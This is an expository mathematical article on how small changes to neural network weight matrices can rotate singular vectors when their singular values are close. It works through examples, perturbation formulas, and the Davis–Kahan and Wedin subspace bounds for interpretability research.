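# Stability of singular vectors and singular subspaces in neural network weights

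## Singular vectors, ties and angles between subspaces

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a number for the strength of the link. A neural network stores most of what it has learned in matrices, called its weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, use the SVD to turn a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries into an ordered list of directions. Some also assign a meaning to each direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) argues that these directions tend to line up with the concepts a network represents, and *Beyond Components* (2025) treats single directions as units with their own functions.

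Interpreting individual singular vectors assumes that the matrix determines their directions. Often it does, but sometimes it determines only the plane or larger subspace that they span. The particular vectors a computer returns then depend partly on how it computed them.

### The decomposition and two norms

Let W be a matrix with m rows and n columns, so that it turns an input vector x of length n into an output vector Wx of length m. Its SVD is

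W = UΣVᵀ = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

The columns v_i of V are the right singular vectors, or input directions. The columns u_i of U are the left singular vectors, or output directions. Each set is orthonormal, meaning that its vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The singular values σ_i are non-negative and listed in decreasing order, and the rank of W is the number of them above zero. The output Wx is the sum of the vectors u_i, each multiplied by σ_i and by the component of x along v_i. In particular, Wv_i = σ_iu_i.

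One can find the pieces greedily. v_1 is a unit vector that W stretches the most, σ_1 is the factor by which W stretches it, and u_1 is the direction of Wv_1. Then v_2 is a unit vector that W stretches the most among those perpendicular to v_1, and so on. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an online explainer, proves the decomposition this way. The only step that takes work is showing that the outputs are perpendicular too. If Wv_1 and Wv_2 were not perpendicular, tilting v_1 slightly towards or away from v_2 would give a direction that W stretches more, which contradicts the choice of v_1.

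For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) maps (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). So σ_1 = 2 with v_1 = (0, 1) and u_1 = (1, 0), and σ_2 = 1 with v_2 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1). The matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 2 and 1 and point along u_1 and u_2.

There are two common ways to measure the size of a matrix. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch a unit vector. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example these are 2 and √5, about 2.24. They can differ much more in large matrices. The 768×768 identity matrix, for instance, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 27.7. Keeping only the first k terms of the SVD gives the closest matrix of rank k under either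 norm, which is one reason people look at the leading singular vectors first.

The norms also measure the change between two versions of a weight matrix, W_A and W_B, such as those before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). This change, or perturbation, is E = W_B − W_A. ‖E‖ is the largest effect the change has on any single input direction, and ‖E‖_F measures its total effect over all directions.

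### Which matrices

The matrices in question here come mostly from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description that most interpretability work now uses. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Four kinds of matrix matter:

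- The query-key product W_QᵀW_K scores how strongly one token attends to another.
- The value-output product W_OW_V sets what a head copies from the attended token and where in the residual stream it writes the copy.
- The MLP input matrix computes the activations of the layer's neurons from the residual stream.
- The MLP output matrix turns those activations back into a vector and adds it to the stream.

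The labels "input" and "output" don't fit the query-key product well, because it yields a score. Franco and colleagues write the score for a querying token r and an attended token s as the sum of σ_i(rᵀu_i)(v_iᵀs). Here u_i is a direction in the querying token and v_i is one in the attended token, so u_i is not an output direction. Some papers also multiply vectors from the other side. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes value-output products, has left singular vectors as inputs and right ones as outputs, the reverse of the convention above. The mathematics is the same, but a reader who compares "the left singular vectors" of two papers may be comparing one head's input directions with another's output directions.

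Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore carry no special meaning. The SVD is useful here because it takes its axes from the matrix instead of from these coordinates. If the stream rotates, the singular vectors rotate with it and the singular values stay the same. This is an advantage provided that the matrix determines a definite set of axes.

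### Signs and ties

Even in the best case, the SVD does not determine the signs of the singular vectors. Flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i gives an equally valid decomposition, since (−u_i)(−v_i)ᵀ = u_iv_iᵀ, but flipping only one changes the matrix. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008) remarked in *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition* that people seldom mention this ambiguity, although it can affect their conclusions. It affects any interpretation that attaches one concept to the positive end of a direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) deals with this by interpreting both ends separately. For a model with 512 heads, the top three vectors from each of four matrices per head then give 12,288 candidate features instead of 6,144.

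Signs are a nuisance, but a manageable one: take absolute values, or look at both ends. Ties are worse. Suppose σ_1 = σ_2 = σ > 0. Put the two output directions side by side in a matrix S = [u_1 u_2] and the two input directions in T = [v_1 v_2], and let R be any 2×2 rotation, so that RRᵀ = I. Then

σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ = σSTᵀ

(SR)(σI)(TR)ᵀ = σSRRᵀTᵀ = σSTᵀ

The rotated pairs, the columns of SR and TR, reproduce the same matrix exactly. The rotation must be the same on both sides so that R and Rᵀ cancel in the middle. The singular values must also be equal, because otherwise the middle factor would change from a diagonal matrix D to RDRᵀ, which differs from D for a general rotation. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) states the general rule that a non-zero singular value occurring r times leaves an r×r orthogonal matrix free to choose, and that if all the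 non-zero values are distinct, only the signs of their vectors are free.

In the small example, changing the 2 to a 1 makes the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The old pairs of singular vectors still work. So does the pair that sends (1, 1)/√2 to itself, together with the pair that sends (1, −1)/√2 to (−1, 1)/√2, and so does every rotation in between. The matrix now stretches every direction in the plane by the same factor, so the ellipse becomes a circle, which has no longest axis to pick out one direction over another.

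Even with a tie, the matrix still determines the input plane, the output plane, the stretch σ, and the matching between the planes, since each unit vector v in the input plane is paired with Wv/σ. One line in the plane could still matter to the network, for example because the vectors that reach the matrix lie mostly along it or because a later layer uses only the component along it. Evidence for that line has to come from those vectors or that layer, because an SVD of this matrix cannot provide it.

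Exact ties between singular values almost never happen by accident. *Multiple eigenvalues* (2007) approaches the question of how often they occur by counting dimensions. For a single pair of equal non-zero values, setting σ_1 = σ_2 removes one degree of freedom. Rotating the two left singular vectors and the two right singular vectors by the same angle then no longer changes the matrix, which removes a second. The tied matrices therefore form a set two dimensions smaller than the space of all matrices, and a matrix with random entries has zero probability of landing in it.

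When several singular values are zero, their left and right singular vectors can rotate independently, whereas those for a repeated nonzero value must rotate together. Zeros are common in transformers. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head works in 64, so a head's query-key and value-output products are 768×768 matrices of rank at most 64. Each product therefore has at least 704 singular values equal to zero, and the vectors that belong to them should not be interpreted because they are arbitrary.

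Software still has to return some answer. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, warns that U and V are neither unique nor continuous in the matrix, and that different hardware and software may compute different singular vectors. It also warns that derivatives taken through the singular vectors become numerically unstable when two singular values are close. Exact ties are very rare but deserve attention because, near a tie, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors about as freely as a change of software can at the tie itself.

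### Angles between subspaces

If the axes may be arbitrary, two models should be compared with a measure that does not depend on them. The measure should compare singular subspaces, each spanned by a chosen set of left, or of right, singular vectors. Let U_A and U_B be matrices whose k orthonormal columns span two such subspaces of a d-dimensional space. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains that ‖U_A − U_B‖ is an unsuitable distance because it can be large even when the two subspaces coincide. For any k×k rotation R, the columns of U_AR span the same subspace as those of U_A.

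Principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The k×k matrix U_AᵀU_B contains the cosines of the angles between the columns of U_A and the columns of U_B. Its singular values lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles θ_1 ≤ … ≤ θ_k. The first, θ_1, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ_2, is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For k = 1, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between two lines.

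When singular values are tied, two bases for the same subspace can differ by a rotation R, so that U_B = U_AR and U_AᵀU_B = R. The singular values of R are all 1, so every principal angle is zero. Matching the columns one by one can give low cosines even though the subspace has not changed. If R turns a plane by 45 degrees, each vector has a cosine of 0.71 with its original, and at 90 degrees the cosine is 0.

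The sin Θ distance is a common way to reduce the angles between two subspaces to one number. Its spectral form is the sine of the largest angle, which equals the spectral norm of the difference between the projections onto the two subspaces, ‖U_AU_Aᵀ − U_BU_Bᵀ‖. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives a short proof. The idea is that a unit vector in one subspace at angle θ to the other has a component of length cos θ inside that other subspace and a component of length sin θ perpendicular to it, so the largest sine is the length of the largest perpendicular component. *Geometric Fluctuations of the sinΘ Distance in High-Dimensional Principal Subspace Estimation* (2026) studies the Frobenius form, which is the square root of the sum of the squared sines.

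The other summary is the mean subspace overlap, ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²_F / k, which is the average of cos²θ_i over the k angles. It equals 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. When the dimensions differ, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller one, so a value of 1 means the larger subspace contains the smaller.

Overlap between subspaces has to be compared with a baseline, because random subspaces also overlap. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space favours no direction, so it captures on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of any fixed unit vector, and the expected mean overlap is k/d. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measures the overlap between subspaces of attention heads within the same layer of GPT-2 small, where the baseline is 64/768, or 0.083. A randomly initialized copy of the model had exactly this overlap, while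 the pretrained model ranged from about 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. The first layer's overlap is small on a scale that ends at 1, but it is 1.8 times the baseline.

The two summaries can rank pairs of subspaces in opposite orders. Let e_1, e_2, … be coordinate axes, let the first subspace be the span of e_1 to e_50, and let the second be the span of e_1 to e_49 together with e_51. Forty-nine of the angles are 0 and the last is 90 degrees. The spectral sin Θ distance is 1, its maximum, while the mean overlap is 49/50 = 0.98. If all fifty angles are instead 30 degrees, the sin Θ distance falls to 0.5 and the mean overlap falls to 0.75. The subspaces are then closer than before by the sin Θ distance but further apart by the mean overlap. It makes sense to report both measures or, better, the whole list of angles.

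The first of those cases can arise without any change to the matrix. If σ_50 = σ_51, the subspace spanned by the top 50 singular vectors is not unique, and two correct decompositions of the same matrix can return exactly these two subspaces. Comparing subspaces instead of individual vectors removes the arbitrary choice of axes only if the cutoff does not separate equal singular values.

Several papers have made comparisons of this kind. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a low-rank method of fine-tuning, compared the leading singular directions of updates trained at different ranks and from different random seeds. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) computes the mean overlap between the top 16 left singular vectors of pairs of updates, and *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) tracks the overlap of right singular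 subspaces between training runs as k grows. Much interpretability work still uses single vectors, however, which makes differences between models harder to interpret. If a researcher has attached a meaning to u_3 in a pretrained model and u_3 points in a different direction after fine-tuning, the network may have dropped or altered something it used to compute. Alternatively, the plane containing u_3 and u_4 may be unchanged, and the two vectors may only be a different choice of axes within it.

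## How a small gap lets a small change rotate singular vectors

When two singular values are close, a small change to the weights can rotate their singular vectors a long way within the plane they span, while the plane itself barely moves. How far a singular vector or subspace rotates depends on the size of the change relative to the gap. For a single vector, the gap is the distance from its singular value to the nearest other one. For a subspace, it is the smallest distance between a singular value that belongs to the subspace and one that doesn't.

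### Two close singular values

Start with a 2×2 diagonal matrix whose entries are positive and a distance δ apart, the larger one first. Its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Now put a small number ε in both off-diagonal places. The matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are still positive, so its left and right singular vectors coincide and there is only one angle to find. In axes turned by θ, the off-diagonal entry becomes

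ε cos 2θ − (δ/2) sin 2θ

The new singular vectors are the axes in which this entry is zero, which gives

tan 2θ = 2ε/δ

The rotation angle θ depends only on the ratio ε/δ, so a change of 0.001 across a gap of 0.001 turns the vectors as far as a change of 1 across a gap of 1. For small angles, the formula reduces to θ ≈ ε/δ in radians. The last column of this table gives this approximation in degrees.

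| ε/δ | Angle θ | Small-angle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 0.57° |
| 0.1 | 5.65° | 5.73° |
| 1 | 31.7° | 57.3° |
| 10 | 43.6° | 573° |

The angle levels off at 45 degrees. Let x be a unit vector at angle θ to the first axis, and call the new matrix M. Then xᵀMx is a constant plus (δ/2) cos 2θ + ε sin 2θ, and the leading singular vector is the x that maximizes this sum. The cosine term comes from the original matrix and peaks at 0 degrees, while the sine term comes from the change and peaks at 45 degrees. The sum peaks in between, close to 0 degrees if the gap is much larger than the change and close to 45 if it is much smaller. Two singular values are near-degenerate when their gap is no larger than the perturbation that acts between their vectors, which here means δ ≤ ε.

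The 45-degree limit holds because the change did not alter the diagonal entries. In general, δ is the difference between the diagonal entries after the change. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* has an example in which the diagonal entries start as 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the perturbation makes both equal to 1 while adding ε off the diagonal. The leading vector then turns by exactly 45 degrees, however small ε is. If the perturbation makes the second diagonal entry the larger one, the angle exceeds 45 degrees and can approach 90, where the two vectors have swapped places.

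### A 3×3 example

With a third direction, we can track the plane spanned by the first two singular vectors as well as the vectors themselves. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 5.00, 4.98 and 1.00, and let E have zeros on the diagonal and 0.02 everywhere else. The spectral norm of E is 0.04, less than 1% of that of W. W and W + E are both symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so the left and right singular vectors of each matrix are again the same.

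| Old value | New value | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 5.0125 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.850, 0.527, 0.007) |
| 4.98 | 4.9676 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.527, 0.850, 0.002) |
| 1.00 | 0.9998 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.005, −0.005, 1.000) |

The first two vectors have each turned by about 32 degrees, so their cosines with the old ones are 0.85. The 2×2 formula with ε = δ = 0.02 gives 31.7 degrees, and the third direction adds less than a tenth of a degree. The plane spanned by the first two vectors has tilted by only 0.40 degrees. This equals the angle between the old and new third vectors, because each is perpendicular to the corresponding plane. The mean subspace overlap of the old and new planes is 0.99998.

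The same entries of 0.02 in E produce both angles. The angles differ because the gap between the first two singular values is 0.02, while the gap between either of them and the third is about 4. If the second singular value had been 4.00 instead of 4.98, the same E would have rotated the first two vectors by just over 1 degree.

The change also barely affects what the matrix does to the old v_1. W maps (1, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0), and W + E maps it to (5, 0.02, 0.02), a difference of less than 0.6%. Someone who had attached a meaning to v_1 and looked only at the new v_1 would see that it had rotated by 32 degrees. Multiplying the old v_1 by W + E would show that the output for that direction had hardly changed.

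Rounding errors can also rotate singular vectors when the gap is small. LAPACK's *Further Details*, part of the manual for a standard linear-algebra library, gives an error estimate for a computed singular vector that is inversely proportional to that vector's own gap. The estimate for a space spanned by several vectors uses the gap around the whole set instead. The space spanned by a cluster, meaning a run of near-degenerate singular values with clear gaps on either side, can therefore be well determined even when the individual vectors are not. In the 3×3 example, a relative rounding error of 6×10⁻⁸, typical of single-precision arithmetic, gives an estimate for the first vector of 6×10⁻⁸ × 5/0.02, or less than a thousandth of a degree. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by far more than rounding does.

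### The first-order formula

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not square, so the left and right vectors need separate angles. Suppose that W becomes W + E, and write the new i-th pair of vectors as

u_i + Σ_j g_ju_j and v_i + Σ_j h_jv_j

where j runs over the other singular vectors and the numbers g_j and h_j are small. The new pair must satisfy the defining equations of the SVD: W + E maps the new input vector to a multiple of the new output vector, and the transpose maps it back. Take the component of the first equation along u_j and of the second along v_j, and drop products of small quantities. This leaves

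σ_jh_j + a = σ_ig_j

σ_jg_j + b = σ_ih_j

with a = u_jᵀEv_i and b = u_iᵀEv_j. The number a measures how strongly E links the input direction v_i to the output direction u_j, and b measures the link from v_j to u_i. Adding the two equations gives the sum of g_j and h_j, and subtracting them gives the difference:

g_j + h_j = (a + b)/(σ_i − σ_j)

g_j − h_j = (a − b)/(σ_i + σ_j)

The changes in the two vectors are therefore

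g_j = ½[(a + b)/(σ_i − σ_j) + (a − b)/(σ_i + σ_j)]

h_j = ½[(a + b)/(σ_i − σ_j) − (a − b)/(σ_i + σ_j)]

Only a + b is divided by the difference between the singular values, so a small gap amplifies only a + b. The amplified term has the same sign in both formulas, so u_i and v_i turn together by nearly the same angle, as they must when the singular values are exactly equal.

The 3×3 example had a = b = 0.02 for its first two vectors. If one entry becomes −0.02, then a + b = 0 and the large term vanishes. The left and right vectors then turn in opposite directions within their planes, by 0.02/9.98 radians, or about 0.11 degrees. The size of E and the gap are unchanged, so a small gap makes a large rotation possible, but whether one occurs depends on the entries of E. In random perturbations, a and b seldom cancel this exactly. A later section covers their typical values.

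*Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors* (Okša, 2007) gives the coefficient for the left vector as (σ_ia + σ_jb)/(σ_i² − σ_j²), which is algebraically equal to the formula above. G. W. Stewart's textbook *Matrix Algorithms* (2001) wrongly has a minus sign in place of the plus. With the minus sign and a = b, the difference of the singular values cancels out of the fraction. The coefficient for the first two vectors of the 3×3 example would then correspond to a rotation of only 0.11 degrees, and a reader would wrongly conclude that these vectors are stable.

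The term with a − b is harmless only while σ_i + σ_j is large compared with E. Near the bottom of the spectrum both denominators can be small, and the left and right vectors can then move independently. The extreme case is a direction outside the range of the matrix. Let w be a unit vector perpendicular to every left singular vector with a non-zero singular value. Setting σ_j = 0 in Okša's fraction gives the component of the change in u_i along w:

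wᵀEv_i/σ_i

Similarly, v_i moves by u_iᵀEz/σ_i along a unit vector z that is perpendicular to every right singular vector with a non-zero singular value. In both cases, σ_i takes the place of the gap. The query-key and value-output products of attention heads have many such directions on both the left and the right, so a singular vector with a small singular value may be unstable even when no other non-zero singular value is close to its own. If σ_i = 0.1 and wᵀEv_i = 0.02, u_i rotates about 11 degrees towards w. The derivatives in PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd* contain the same denominators, σ_i² − σ_j² and, for rectangular matrices, σ_i.

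### Where the formula fails

The derivation dropped products of small quantities, so it needs the resulting angles to be small. The table above shows how it breaks down. The estimate is nearly exact when ε is a tenth of the gap, almost twice the true angle when they are equal, and meaningless at 573 degrees. For two singular values there is an exact version. Let d_i = σ_i + u_iᵀEv_i and d_j = σ_j + u_jᵀEv_j be the diagonal entries after the change, and let θ_u and θ_v be the angles by which the left and right vectors turn. Then

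tan(θ_u + θ_v) = (a + b)/(d_i − d_j)

tan(θ_u − θ_v) = (a − b)/(d_i + d_j)

For small angles and small changes to the diagonal, these formulas reduce to the first-order ones. When a = b and the diagonal entries of E are zero, they again give tan 2θ = 2ε/δ.

At an exact tie, the first-order formula divides by zero because it assumes that W has definite singular vectors. The perturbation E then determines the singular vectors within the tied subspaces. Let S and T again hold the tied output and input directions. To first order, the new left vectors are SR and the new right vectors are TR, where the columns of R are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of SᵀET. This is still approximately true when the gap is much smaller than a + b. If fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained model produces different perturbations E, the copies can therefore have quite different singular vectors in nearly the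 same plane, with neither pair close to the pretrained one.

The plane spanned by u_1 and u_2 avoids these problems because rotations inside it cancel. Exchanging i and j in the formula reverses its sign, so if u_1 gains g times u_2, then u_2 loses g times u_1. To first order, this rotates the pair within the plane. Only components along other singular vectors can tilt the plane, and those have the outer gap in the denominator. A similar cancellation stabilizes the rank-2 part of the matrix, σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ. *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* (2020) gives an example with σ_1 = σ_2. The perturbation changed the rank-2 part by 0.3016 in Frobenius norm, and a first-order formula for the whole part predicted the result with an error of 0.0043.

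### Singular values that approach and separate

Training produces a sequence of weight matrices, and singular values that start well apart can come close as it proceeds. One example is the matrix with rows (5 + t, 0.02) and (0.02, 5 − t) as t rises from −0.2 to 0.2.

| t | σ_1 | σ_2 | Angle from the first axis to v_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 5.201 | 4.799 | 87.1° |
| −0.02 | 5.028 | 4.972 | 67.5° |
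| 0 | 5.020 | 4.980 | 45.0° |
| 0.02 | 5.028 | 4.972 | 22.5° |
| 0.20 | 5.201 | 4.799 | 2.9° |

The diagonal entries cross at t = 0, but the singular values only come within 0.04 of each other before separating again, which physicists call an avoided crossing. The leading vector v_1 starts near the second axis and ends near the first, making more than half of the turn in the middle tenth of the path. The second vector starts near the first axis and ends near the second. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, the singular values would meet at t = 0, and v_1 would jump from the second axis to the first.

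Along a single smooth path, singular values usually avoid crossing, because a tie generally requires adjusting two parameters and a path has only one. *Cusp bifurcations* (2024) states the general result that ties should be expected at isolated points when a matrix depends on two real parameters. Symmetries, or a block structure that keeps two directions from interacting, can still produce true crossings. While the singular values stay distinct and non-zero, the singular vectors can follow the path smoothly. Dieci and Pugliese (2024), in *SVD, joint-MVD, Berry phase, and generic loss of rank*, give the differential equations for this motion. Their coefficients are those of the first-order formula with E replaced by the matrix's rate of change, so they give the exact speed of rotation, whereas the formula approximates the rotation over a finite step. The vectors can turn faster when the gap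 is smaller.

Patera and Pugliese (2025), in *Avoided crossings, degeneracies and Berry phases in the spectrum of quantum noise*, computed this effect in a larger system, a model of an optical resonator with 51 modes. As the frequency varied, the largest singular value had ten avoided crossings with the second largest. Near the crossings, the singular vectors rotated quickly but smoothly and exchanged directions.

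This makes "the same singular vector" ambiguous. Suppose we save checkpoints (copies of the weights) at t = −0.2 and t = 0.2. If we match vectors by rank, the old v_1 is paired with the new v_1, and their cosine is 0.10, which looks like a new direction. If we match by similarity, the old v_1 is paired with the new v_2, and their cosine is 0.995. On that reading, both directions are nearly unchanged, but one singular value fell from 5.2 to 4.8 and the other rose by the same amount. Matching by similarity is more informative for these two matrices because it reflects what the matrix does to each input direction.

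Matching singular vectors by similarity can also fail. If the second checkpoint falls at t = 0, the old v_1 has a cosine of 0.74 with one new vector and 0.67 with the other, so neither is a clear match. If the checkpoints are closely spaced, each v_1 resembles the v_1 just before it, and a chain of good matches leads from the second axis to the first. The chain follows the top-ranked vector as its direction changes, whereas matching across one long step pairs vectors with similar directions but different ranks. Patera and Pugliese warn that collecting separate decompositions at different parameter values can make an avoided crossing look like a true one. Programs that follow singular vectors along a path sometimes drop the ordering on purpose. *On dense subsets of matrices with distinct eigenvalues and distinct singular values* (2020) restates the result that a path of matrices with analytic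 entries always has an analytic SVD, even through ties, provided the singular values may change sign and appear in any order.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) applies a similar mathematical description to neural network training, using the eigenvalues λ_j and eigenvectors u_j of a Gram matrix G, a table of inner products computed over a sliding window of training steps. The second derivative of λ_j contains the sum over i ≠ j of 2|u_iᵀ(dG/dt)u_j|²/(λ_j − λ_i). This term pushes close eigenvalues apart, and the coupling in its numerator also rotates their eigenvectors. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives a comparable repulsion between the squared singular values of weight matrices when the gradient is negligible and only the noise of stochastic gradient descent moves the weights. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues,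 2024) argues that repulsion is a general feature of such training. Repulsion makes exact ties unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee gaps that are large compared with the next change to the weights.

### Why the singular values move so little

Singular values have no comparable weakness. Weyl's inequality, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* states for general matrices, bounds the movement of every one of them:

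|σ_i(W + E) − σ_i(W)| ≤ ‖E‖

Adding E moves each singular value by at most ‖E‖, however small the gap. This is because σ_i is the largest number s for which W stretches every unit vector in some i-dimensional space of inputs to length at least s. Adding E changes each of those lengths by at most ‖E‖, so it can't change σ_i by more than ‖E‖. In the 3×3 example, ‖E‖ is 0.04, and the largest movement of a singular value was 0.0125. According to PyTorch's documentation, derivatives of the singular values alone are always numerically stable, unlike those that involve the singular vectors.

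Stable singular values across checkpoints are therefore weak evidence that the singular vectors are stable. In the avoided crossing above, the singular values at t = −0.2 and t = 0.2 are identical, but v_1 turns by 84 degrees between them.

Weyl's inequality does help identify which groups of singular vectors can stay distinct from the rest. Two neighbouring singular values can approach each other by at most 2‖E‖, so a gap wider than that can't close. In the 3×3 example, 2‖E‖ is 0.08, so the values 5.00 and 4.98 could become equal, but the gap of 3.98 below them must stay at 3.90 or more. The Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems use such a gap to bound how far the subspace spanned by the group can rotate.

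## The Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds

Both theorems limit how far a subspace can turn by dividing the size of the change by a gap. Davis and Kahan's theorem of 1970 covers symmetric matrices, and Wedin's of 1972 covers the singular subspaces of any matrix. Both come in several versions, with different gaps and constants, and the choice of version can determine whether the bound is informative for a given weight matrix.

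### Davis and Kahan's theorem

Let W and E be symmetric n×n matrices. Choose k eigenvectors of W to keep, and make them the columns of a matrix K. Keep k eigenvectors of W + E as well, normally those with the same ranks, and make the n − k discarded ones the columns of a matrix N. Write λ_i for the kept eigenvalues of W and λ′_p for the discarded eigenvalues of W + E. Suppose that every λ_i lies in an interval [α, β], and that every λ′_p is either at most α − Δ or at least β + Δ, for some Δ > 0. Then

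sin θ_k ≤ ‖EK‖/Δ ≤ ‖E‖/Δ

where θ_k is the largest principal angle between the two kept subspaces. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* adds that the theorem still holds if the discarded eigenvalues lie inside the interval and the kept ones outside it. It also holds in the Frobenius norm, with the Frobenius sin Θ distance on the left and ‖EK‖_F on the right.

The gap Δ is the distance from the kept eigenvalues of W to the discarded eigenvalues of W + E, and the proof shows why it involves both matrices.

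### Proof of the bound

Let X = NᵀK. Its entry X_pi is the component of the i-th kept vector of W along the p-th discarded vector of W + E, and its largest singular value is sin θ_k. The columns of K are eigenvectors of W, and those of N are eigenvectors of W + E, so

NᵀWK = XΛ_K

Nᵀ(W + E)K = Λ_NX

where Λ_K and Λ_N are diagonal matrices holding the λ_i and the λ′_p. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

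Λ_NX − XΛ_K = NᵀEK

This is a Sylvester equation, the name for an equation of the form AX − XB = C with X unknown. Because Λ_K and Λ_N are diagonal, it splits into one equation for each entry:

X_pi = n_pᵀEk_i/(λ′_p − λ_i)

This is exact, unlike the first-order formula, because the derivation drops no small quantities. In the 3×3 example, where W is diagonal with entries 5.00, 4.98 and 1.00, take k_1 to be the old first vector. The numerator n_pᵀEk_1 is 0.017 for the new second vector and 0.020 for the new third one. The denominators have absolute values 0.032 and 4.00, so the components are 0.53 and 0.005.

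Every denominator has absolute value at least Δ, and multiplying by Nᵀ cannot increase the norm, so ‖X‖_F ≤ ‖NᵀEK‖_F/Δ ≤ ‖EK‖_F/Δ. This proves the Frobenius version. The spectral norm needs a different argument, because shrinking the entries of a matrix can raise its spectral norm. Subtracting (α + β)/2 times the identity from both W and W + E leaves the eigenvectors and E unchanged and centers the interval on zero. With γ = (β − α)/2, the kept eigenvalues now have absolute value at most γ and the discarded ones at least γ + Δ. Hence ‖Λ_NX‖ ≥ (γ + Δ)‖X‖ and ‖XΛ_K‖ ≤ γ‖X‖, so the left side of the Sylvester equation has norm at least Δ‖X‖. The right side has norm at most ‖EK‖, so ‖X‖ ≤ ‖EK‖/Δ.

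The gaps between kept eigenvalues do not appear in the bound because every denominator is the difference between a kept eigenvalue and a discarded one. Two kept eigenvalues can be arbitrarily close, or equal, without making any denominator small.

If the kept and discarded eigenvalues alternate along the real line, no single interval separates them and the centering step fails. The Frobenius-norm bound still holds because it needs only the distances between kept and discarded eigenvalues. In the spectral norm, the bound becomes (π/2)‖E‖/Δ. *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) describes π/2 as the best possible constant for an arbitrary selection of eigenvalues.

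### Wedin's theorem

A general matrix has left and right singular vectors, and an error on one side feeds into the other. Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, handled both sides at once. Let U′ and V′ hold the kept left and right singular vectors of W + E. Suppose that the discarded singular values of W are at most α and the kept singular values of W + E are at least α + δ, with α ≥ 0 and δ > 0. Directions outside the range of W, or in its null space, count as discarded with singular value 0. Then the largest angle between the left subspaces and the largest angle between the right subspaces both satisfy

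sin θ_k ≤ max(‖EV′‖, ‖EᵀU′‖)/δ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

The proof parallels the symmetric one. Take a discarded pair u_p, v_p of W and a kept pair u′_i, v′_i of W + E, and let x = u_pᵀu′_i and y = v_pᵀv′_i. The defining equations of the SVD give

σ′_ix = σ_py + u_pᵀEv′_i

σ′_iy = σ_px + u′_iᵀEv_p

Let X be the matrix of the numbers x, Y the matrix of the numbers y, and ε the larger of ‖EV′‖ and ‖EᵀU′‖. Taking norms gives (α + δ)‖X‖ ≤ α‖Y‖ + ε, and the same inequality holds with X and Y exchanged. If t is the larger of ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖, then (α + δ)t ≤ αt + ε, so t ≤ ε/δ.

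Solving the two equations for x gives

x = (σ′_iu_pᵀEv′_i + σ_pu′_iᵀEv_p)/(σ′_i² − σ_p²)

Lyu and Wang (2020) base their results in *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* on this exact formula. It is Okša's first-order fraction with some of the old vectors and singular values replaced by the new ones. The only differences between singular values in the formula are again those between kept and discarded values.

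Wedin's bound is the same for both sides, although the two sides can turn by different amounts. Let W = σuvᵀ have rank 1, and let E = εuzᵀ with z perpendicular to v. The output direction stays at u, while the input direction turns by arctan(ε/σ). Wedin also gives a sharper form. Let μ_1 measure how strongly E maps the kept inputs to discarded outputs, let μ_2 measure how strongly it maps discarded inputs to the kept outputs, and let κ = α/(α + δ). The two inequalities then lead to

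sin θ_k ≤ (μ_1 + κμ_2)/((1 + κ)δ)

for the left subspaces, with μ_1 and μ_2 exchanged for the right ones. In the rank-1 example κ = 0 and μ_1 = 0, so the left bound is zero, as it should be. Near a tie κ is close to 1, and both bounds approach the average of μ_1 and μ_2 divided by δ. This fits the earlier finding that left and right vectors turn together when their singular values are close. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) develops separate bounds for the two sides.

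### Which gap, and where the constants come from

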